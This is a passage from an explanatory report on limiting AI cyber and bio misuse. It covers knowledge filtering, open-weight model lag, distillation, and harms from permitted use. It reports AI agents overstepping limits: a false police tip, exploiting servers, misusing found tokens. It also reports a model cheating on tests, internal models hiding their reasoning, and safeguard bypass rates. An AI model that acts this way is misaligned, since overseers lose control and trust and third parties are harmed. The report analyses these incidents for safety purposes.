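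It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
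|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The new training raised the score by 47.7 percentage points, compared with 57.2 if nothing had been removed, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. The share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would not hinder an attacker much. Someone with two suitable flaws to try, each with an independent 81% chance of success, would have a 96% chance of exploiting at least one, compared with 99% using the unreduced model.

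Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. By that standard a cut of 9.5 points can matter, because it moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's rival open model, which scored 85.7% on the same test, to below it.

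The remaining ability is considerable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

### Why coding skill brings hacking skill with it

Moonshot AI did not test a model trained without security material from the beginning. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that the company continued training an existing model. K3 could already exploit a third of the flaws in the test, so it had learned a good deal about security. A model whose data was filtered throughout pretraining might have scored well below 81%.

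Much of the ability is still likely to return. To write an exploit, a programmer reads the code, guesses where it mishandles its input, runs the program, studies the crash and tries again. Debugging involves nearly the same steps. A model that has never read about a kind of attack may still notice that a program writes past the end of its memory, because it has to notice this to repair the program. The flaw is in the source code, so the model can work out much of what it was never taught.

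The model also gets quick feedback, because an exploit works or fails within seconds and an AI agent can try hundreds of variations in an afternoon. It can look up missing facts in public databases of known flaws and in security researchers' detailed accounts of how they exploited them. This is the open-book problem again, with more material available and less need for an expert to interpret it.

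Small groups can also retrain models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven people improved the coding and cybersecurity skills of existing open-weight models through further training. A developer that removes hacking knowledge before releasing a model therefore has to expect others to add it back, including security researchers with good reasons to do so.

### Separable facts and general skill

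Removing dangerous knowledge works best when the danger lies in specific facts that a model cannot derive from everything else it learns and that an attacker would have trouble supplying. Biology meets the first condition better than cybersecurity does, but neither field currently meets the second very well.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| What filtering removes | Facts that scientists learned from observation and experiments | Descriptions of attacks, and practice in carrying them out |
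| Whether general skill can replace it | Only partly, since many results are impossible to predict by reasoning | Largely, since the model can study the target's code |
| How a user checks an answer | Laboratory work, often over days or weeks | Running a program, often within seconds |
| Measured effect of removal | Down to chance in one of the *Deep Ignorance* tests | From 90.5% to 81% in Moonshot's test |

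The last row exaggerates the difference between the fields. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a small model's training data from the start and tested its recall of facts, while Moonshot filtered the data for the later training of a model with nearly 3 trillion weights and tested whether it could complete a task. A large model may also be better at filling gaps in its knowledge of biology. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on permitted, non-viral experiments restored part of their filtered model's ability with viral proteins, though an unfiltered model given the same further training still performed better.

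Biological work also depends on general skills, such as planning an experiment or finding out why one failed, and filtering out facts about viruses does not remove these skills. The case for filtering is still much stronger in biology, because general skills are of limited use without the facts. It would be even stronger if the most dangerous data were hard to obtain, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the data or the models.

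### The cost to legitimate researchers

When dangerous knowledge is left out of a model's training, the developer cannot make an exception for vetted users, as it could by switching off a request filter. Trustworthy vaccine researchers therefore get a worse model, even though they need one that understands viral proteins.

Removing knowledge of one subject also makes a model worse at related ones. Glarou and Jaggi measured this with a score that rises as a model becomes less likely to give the correct answer. In their largest model, filtering raised the score by 1.27 on medical questions, the intended target, and by 0.44 on biology questions, which they had hoped to protect. With active suppression, the increases were 4.09 and 0.59. Suppression was more selective, raising the medical score about seven times as much as the biology score, compared with about three times for filtering alone.

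In cybersecurity, training models without dangerous knowledge hurts defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that protecting software will require AI with offensive skills. Moonshot says that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets attention. Organisations without access to the restricted tiers of Anthropic and OpenAI may have no better option than an open-weight model, so making that model less capable affects them more than it affects a Glasswing partner.

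Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the knowledge available to trusted people. One technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it in a restricted one, without training two models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a database of the withheld material when a trusted user logs in. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, which is usually a weakness but would be useful here. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes marking dangerous passages in the training text instead of deleting them, and applies the idea to cybersecurity as well. Those passages remain in the training data, so the method probably offers less protection once an attacker has the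 weights.

Another objection is about who decides what counts as dangerous. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that data filtering can be used to suppress specific information. A government could require developers to leave out information about a massacre or an opposition party as easily as information about a virus. Users might not notice the omission, because a model that never learned about a subject may give a vague or mistaken answer instead of a refusal, which would show that the developer is withholding something.

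## Comparable models outside the restrictions

Each restriction described so far applies to one developer's models. An attacker Anthropic turns away can try another company, or download an open-weight model and run it without filters. A restriction on one model therefore limits harm only while no unrestricted model can give the same help.

Reactor regulators do not face this problem. Iodine that escapes from a plant decays and thins out, and a new reactor in another country does not raise the dose at the first plant's boundary. But AI ability outside the restrictions grows, because people keep the open-weight models they have downloaded and developers publish stronger ones every few months. It is as if the background radiation outside a plant kept rising until a leak from the plant made little difference.

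### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers give both the same tests. They then look up when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score.

The research group Epoch AI did this for cybersecurity in October 2026. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that combines several cybersecurity tests into one score. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart explained in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that this put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so it was six to seven months behind. Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

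Epoch measured the lag back from October, but Z.ai had published the weights around the end of August, so the lag was only four to five months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and had grown since because no stronger open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

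In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

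In December AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" because K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest simulated network. On 9 June Anthropic had released this level of hacking ability, as measured by these tests, only to selected organisations. Anyone could download a model with the same level 148 days later.

| Estimate | Field | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Lag |
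|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5, depending on the test | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
| AISI, December | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

### From test scores to harm

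These lags describe test results, and the lag in real harm could be longer or shorter. One reason to expect a longer lag is that open-weight models are further behind on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises their models' scores more than their abilities.

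*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 cheated by breaking its instructions. In separate tests, it succeeded at multi-stage attacks, so cheating does not fully explain its hacking ability.

For many attackers, the lag is shorter than in the tests, because the tests compare open-weight models with closed models that answer every question. A criminal without vetted access cannot use Mythos, and Fable passes flagged requests to a weaker model. The strongest model they can use for an attack may already be open-weight, in which case there is no lag.

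The safeguards on open-weight models are much weaker. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with other open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI's testers asked again.

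Against thousands of poorly protected targets, a cheap, mediocre model may do more damage than an excellent one because an attacker can run it more often. At list prices, a long attack run in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on the simulated network, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

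Hacking is also only part of cybercrime. Criminals buy access to networks from brokers, trade tools and move money. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most of this economy. A model that writes better exploits might therefore change little by itself, while one that is moderately good at many tasks and that criminals can run privately could change a lot. Attackers have begun to experiment with AI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers found open-source AI agents.

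### How ability leaves through permitted answers

Open-weight developers catch up partly through their own research. According to American companies and officials, they also rely heavily on distillation, which usually works like this:

1. The developer collects a large number of questions, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the model shows.
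3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. It trains its own model to produce the answers that remain.

The stronger model's weights stay on its developer's servers, and the developer may be happy to give every answer. No filter for dangerous content would block a request to repair a sorting program. But a million answers like that teach another model to program, and with that skill comes some ability to hack, as Moonshot found. Even if a filter blocked every request for an exploit, the other model would still learn some of the ability to write one.

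Most distillation is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors doing this to Claude without permission. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that models built this way were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

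The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a much larger later figure of 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

If each answer had a thousand words, the total would be roughly 200 billion tokens, more than a third of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their filtered models from scratch. The real amount is unknown because answers vary in length and some of the traffic may have had other purposes. For example, a company's programmers can use Claude to write ordinary software, which would violate a regional ban but would not be distillation.

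### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the accusation official in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies spread requests over direct accounts, cloud platforms and relays, and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one.

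China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run *Global Times*, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, and it now accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Chen and Li also object that the agencies published no evidence.

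The agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. They complain that the companies used hidden routes to get around regional bans and terms of use. Other developers' use of distillation does not answer this complaint, but it does mean that distillation alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for others to build on.

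Sources disagree more deeply about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chinese commentators credit the companies' own open-source innovation.

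Some details in the advisory do not support the strongest version of its claim. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot had scheduled the release of K3's weights for the end of July, when Fable had been on sale for only about five weeks in total. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the best public models when its weights came out. If Moonshot released them on schedule, K3 had only matched models from before Fable.

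GLM-5.3's results are also hard to explain by copying alone. According to Axios, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5, which redirects many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. A developer copying Fable 5 could learn little from the requests it redirects. But Fable 5's filters could also have lowered its score on the test, so the comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability.

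None of this shows that distillation is unimportant. Only the Chinese companies could measure its contribution, by training the same model with and without the distilled answers. If distillation is the main cause of China's progress, American developers can lengthen their lead by guarding their models' answers better, but if the Chinese companies' own research matters more, open-weight models will keep catching up however well the filters work.

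### Filters against distillation

One of Fable 5's filters checks for distillation and sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that distilling Fable could indirectly spread near-frontier abilities, which others might then release without safeguards.

Distillation is harder for this filter to detect than dangerous content would be, because the individual requests are harmless. The filter has to rely on patterns, such as one account sending questions at a constant rate all night or covering a long list of subjects in order. A company testing its new customer-service chatbot may produce the same patterns. A distiller can also divide the work among many accounts or mix it with other people's traffic on a relay. A flagged distiller still gets answers from Opus 4.8, which are useful for training a weaker model.

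The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and share information to detect campaigns spread over several providers. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. This would probably draw the same objection Anthropic faced in June, when critics objected to Fable secretly giving worse answers to people training language models. If the classifier flagged an honest customer by mistake, that customer would receive unreliable answers without knowing it. Distillers might notice sooner, since the agencies report that distillers test the quality of the data to detect such measures.

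### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic relied on this idea in June, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters and the government restricted the model.

Anthropic gave the same work to other models, and several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Fable had shown how to exploit only one of them, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The bypass therefore added almost no risk. Suspending Fable did not remove these abilities, because anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 still had them.

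The comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and someone using the same bypass might have found other flaws that weaker models would miss. Repeating a discovery can also be easier than making it, particularly if the tester tells the model where to look. Anthropic also had a strong interest in the result because it wanted its product back on sale. But Kimi K2.7 is open to anyone, so other researchers with access to the report could repeat that part of the test.

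Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether to restrict a particular model, but it can hide a rise in total risk. Suppose a criminal with existing tools has a 20% chance of breaking into a certain kind of company, and a new model raises this to 22%. Its developer can argue that the model adds only two percentage points. The next developer starts from 22% and adds another two. After ten such releases the chance is 40%, although no developer added more than two points. Reactor siting avoids this because the dose limit is fixed, and an applicant cannot raise it by citing existing leaks from a neighbouring plant.

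The baseline also depends on other developers' restrictions. If one company publishes a capable model without safeguards, the marginal risk of every similar model falls, so competitors have less reason to keep their own filters. A developer that publishes first therefore affects the risk both through its own model and through the standard it sets for others.

### What a six-month delay is worth

If a comparable open-weight model appears after about six months, restrictions mostly postpone harm. The delay can still be valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar models. Fasano and colleagues make the same case for Project Glasswing, whose partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws before GLM-5.3 came out.

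How much the delay helps depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time. Suppose a restricted model finds 10,000 flaws, and six months later an open-weight model can find and exploit all of them. Without the delay, attackers could have used all 10,000 from the start. The table compares two outcomes, assuming each flaw has the same, independent chance of being fixed.

| After six months | 80% fixed | 30% fixed |
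|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers can still use | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Chance that a company with one of the flaws is still exposed | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that a company with five of the flaws is still exposed | 67% | 99.8% |

If 30% of the flaws are fixed, a company that had five of them gains almost nothing from the delay, because an attacker needs only one. Even if 80% are fixed, the company has a 67% chance of remaining exposed (1 − 0.8⁵). Defenders would have to fix about 98% of the flaws to bring that risk below 10%. The delay therefore protects organisations with few flaws much better than those with many.

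Doubling the rate of repair has roughly the same effect as doubling the lag, and defenders have more control over repairs than over what Moonshot or Z.ai publishes. Fixing 80% of flaws in six months means fixing about 24% of the remaining flaws each month, while fixing 30% means about 6% a month. At the slower rate, defenders would need 27 months to reach 80%. If the lag fell to three months, they would have fixed 55% at the faster rate and 16% at the slower one. Early figures for Anthropic's reports to open-source projects were closer to the slower rate, with 6% patched by late May, though many reports were then only weeks old.

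A flaw also stays open until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can increase the risk in the meantime, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. The model received security fixes that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users.

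The model produced working attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each and without human help. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers ran the experiment offline. They could not repeat it with Chrome, but they think a stronger model or better prompts might succeed.

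For the worked example, this means the 80% should count only fixes that users have installed. If developers publish fixes for 80% of the flaws but only half of the users install them in time, 60% of the possible attacks still work (20% on unfixed flaws and 40% on old versions). Automatic updates may therefore protect more people than finding another thousand flaws would.

### The case for open release

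Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to the customers of a few companies. The argument is serious because many organisations have no access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted tiers. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

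Open weights have other advantages. AISI lists private hosting, which sends no data back to the developer, and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task. A user's copy also keeps working when the developer changes or withdraws its product. After the suspension in June, a hospital might reasonably prefer a model that a government cannot switch off overnight with a letter. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

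The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Chen and Li report that almost 200 American startups asked their government not to cut off access. The committee sees this dependence as a security risk and wants an American alternative. Amazon published Ergo less than two weeks after the committee's report, but by Raschka's measure Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

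The main reply is that a developer cannot recall published weights or tighten their safeguards later. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such safeguards become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model, and the 64 to 100% bypass rates support this claim.

Open release also helps attackers and defenders at different speeds. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to test each update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on. But defenders can protect everyone who runs a widely used piece of software with one repair, and they benefit most if they get the model first.

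Z.ai tried to give them that advantage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. At the repair rates in the example above, two weeks is enough to fix about 12% of known flaws in the good case and 3% in the bad one. The delay is a useful precedent, but it was much too short to do what Project Glasswing attempted.

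Others doubt that restricting any single model is worthwhile. In June, Uren (2026) argued in a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos moot. This was premature, because CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the best open-weight model of the time, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Five months later, K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's tests. Uren was right that the restriction would not last, but it had given defenders those five months.

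A developer that wants to release its weights openly but also give defenders a head start could hold the weights back for longer while giving vetted defenders hosted access. A six-month delay would help much more than a two-week one. But a competitor might publish a similar model after three months. The developer would then have given up its lead, and the remaining three months of delay would protect no one.

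## Harms that arise from permitted use

Customer verification, tiers, filters and bans guard against people who should not have a model or who ask it for something forbidden. Most of these restrictions do not apply when harm arises from a use that the provider or its customer has allowed. For example, a developer's own AI agents can interfere with other people's computers during a test, an intruder can take over an AI tool that a company installed for its staff, and a chatbot can harm someone who uses it as its provider expects.

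### What Anthropic's own agents did

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models doing things on real websites that the company had not intended. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives details of four cases:

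| Model | Place | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A police website | Submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder |
| Mythos Preview | A university's server | Found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the server |
| Mythos 5 | A local government's property map | Found access tokens in a settings file and used them to query the server behind the map |
| Mythos 5 | A state agency's database | Used a token from a public dashboard to get data without paying the fee |

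Anthropic classes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Mythos 5 queried the state database while helping a researcher with a statistics project, and Mythos Preview needed a tool on the university's server for a scientific analysis. A filter for dangerous requests would have flagged neither task.

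Haiku 4.5 was tasked with inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

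Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models, and filling in a form takes no expert skill. Restrictions that tighten as a model's hacking or biology skills grow would therefore not have prevented the false tip.

The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic could monitor this agent much more easily than it can monitor customers, because it ran the agent itself and no relay or stolen account hid the user. But Anthropic began reviewing past tests only in July and looked first for serious cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026).

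Several incidents have arisen during permitted use. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first search had missed. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

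The rate of these incidents is hard to state. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found these four incidents and no others as severe. That is one per 120 million, but the rate is so low mostly because a huge number of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Rijo notes that the October publication gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so readers can't calculate even a rough rate from it.

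Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The new tools blocked every case Anthropic described, but this is a minimum requirement because the company already knew those cases when it ran the test. Anthropic also concedes that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended, is not yet enough by itself. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

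Other developers have had similar incidents. Bot Mutiny mentions OpenAI agents that broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government. It also mentions a May test in which Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites. Google says the model stopped each time.

### Keeping strong models internal

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on a debate within both companies about whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

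Keeping a model internal is the strictest form of hosted access. It removes the customers, and with them the relays, the shared accounts and most of the opportunity for distillation. But thieves could still try to steal the weights, and the developer would still be running its own agents. An internal-only policy would have prevented none of the cases in Anthropic's October publication, because they all came from evaluations or internal work. Similarly, a running reactor can melt down even if it supplies no electricity to anyone.

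Anthropic made much the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

An internal model may be riskier in some ways than a released one. Developers have strong reasons to give it broad permissions for demanding work, such as writing and running code, and fewer outsiders can report its faults. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning, which makes them harder for staff to monitor. Some employees also fear that executives will put profit before safety.

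The policy also hurts defenders, because hospitals and power companies could not use the model to find flaws in their software. One suggestion is to keep the model inside the company but sell products built on it, as Anthropic does with its Claude Security scans. This limits what customers can do with the model, but the developer still has to control the underlying model.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

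On 29 October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies this.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the exchange's own investigation. The attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. In June they infected one engineer's computer, but Binance noticed and replaced it. In September they infected another engineer's computer by posing as an employer and sending a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on its wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets.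 The first five wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

The attackers did not need their own AI account for the step on 20 October. If the tool ran on a hosted model, the provider would have seen requests from Binance, a legitimate customer that would have passed an identity check. A ban would have come too late unless someone at Binance had noticed the intrusion.

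It is unclear how much AI mattered. Constantin mentions warnings from security experts that groups like this may be using AI to carry out their thefts, but most of the steps Binance described, such as fake job offers and malware, did not require it.

The attackers may not have needed Binance's own AI tool either. They had already taken over an engineer's computer and had been studying the staff since June, so they might have reached the wallet developers another way, perhaps more slowly. Even if they did need the tool, the AI developer's restrictions could have done little, because Binance decided what the tool could access.

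### Limits on what an agent can reach

Besides restricting who can use a model, as earlier sections describe, a company can limit what an agent can access and do. It can let the agent visit only listed websites, give it permission to read data but not change it, or require a person to approve each important action. A technical block on submitting forms would have stopped the false tip in Philadelphia, however the model interpreted its instructions.

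These limits resemble a containment building more closely than a request filter does, because they don't depend on recognising a dangerous sentence. The developer can also test them directly. For example, before an evaluation meant to be offline, it can run a short program that tries to contact an outside address from the test environment. This check would probably have revealed the faulty connection behind the four cybersecurity incidents.

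However, a passing test of the software that confines an AI agent is weaker evidence than a passing leak test of a reactor containment, because an agent, unlike steam, can search for a way out. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server because its task was blocked. An agent that can do this may also find flaws in the software that confines it.

Companies can also limit the speed of harm. Suppose an exchange lets its wallets pay out at most an illustrative 2% of their contents per hour unless a second person approves more on a separate device. If staff need three hours to notice and stop a theft, the thieves get about 6%. The cap works like a leak rate. Each stolen coin does separate damage, unlike each piece of a stolen model file, so the loss is proportional to the amount that leaks. But an exchange keeps these wallets online to pay customers quickly, and a low cap would delay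 honest withdrawals on a busy day.

Restrictions on AI agents make them less useful. If people have to approve every step, they save little time and may begin to approve requests without reading them. Evaluations without live internet access are safer but less realistic, so they could miss behaviour that appears only on real websites.

### Ordinary use by a billion people

Harm can also come from conversation alone. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Other private suits followed, some alleging that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It introduced parental controls the month after his parents sued.

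The people suing have to prove these allegations. The overall effect is difficult to measure because chatbots have so many users. Among a billion people, many thousands would die by suicide every year even if chatbots did not exist, so researchers cannot infer how many deaths chatbots caused from the number of users who died. Chatbots may also persuade some people to get help. A court can examine one person's conversations in detail, but to estimate the total effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used chatbots differently.

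Siting rules are little help in limiting harms from permitted use, because they work by keeping most people far from the reactor. More than a billion people use AI, and chatbot companies want people to use their products. If ordinary use seriously harmed one user in a million each year (a hypothetical rate), a billion users would include 1,000 people harmed annually. A developer could reduce this number by having fewer users, but for each person protected, 999,999 others who would not have been harmed would lose access.

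An AI provider could try to exclude only people at risk, but it often doesn't know who they are, and someone who is well now may be in crisis within months. Refusing to answer can also do harm. Blocking a request for malware hurts only the attacker, but a person who writes about suicide and receives an error message may miss a chance to be directed to help.

Radiation protection relies on time and shielding as well as distance, and both time and shielding have rough counterparts in a chatbot. A provider can limit exposure by suggesting a break after several hours of conversation. But nobody has established a safe amount of use, and a heavy user may be fine while someone else is harmed in one evening.

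Age limits are the nearest thing to an exclusion rule. They suit cases involving children, because providers can check age, at least in principle, but they don't protect adults with delusions. A teenager can still use a parent's account, and a strict check would require millions of adults to show identification before asking an ordinary question.

Changes to the product itself protect adults too. A developer can train the model to question a delusion instead of agreeing with it, to respond to signs of crisis by encouraging the user to contact a person who can help, and to keep doing both late in a long conversation. In the example above, a change that halved the rate of harm would protect 500 people a year without excluding anyone. But a mistake, such as an update that makes the model too agreeable, can also reach every user within days.

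## Estimating total leakage and comparing it with a reactor's

For deliberate misuse, we can combine the leakage of the separate restrictions into one number. Leakage excludes harm from permitted use, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because nobody was trying to get past a restriction. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the figures below are invented, but the calculation shows which inputs matter most.

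### Layers and routes

A route is a way of getting a model's help, such as a direct account, a reseller or a downloaded model. An attempt is one person's whole project, such as a break-in at a hospital, rather than a single request. An attempt gets past a layer if the attacker still gets the help they need. For example, usage monitoring stops an attempt only if the provider closes the account before the attacker has enough answers.

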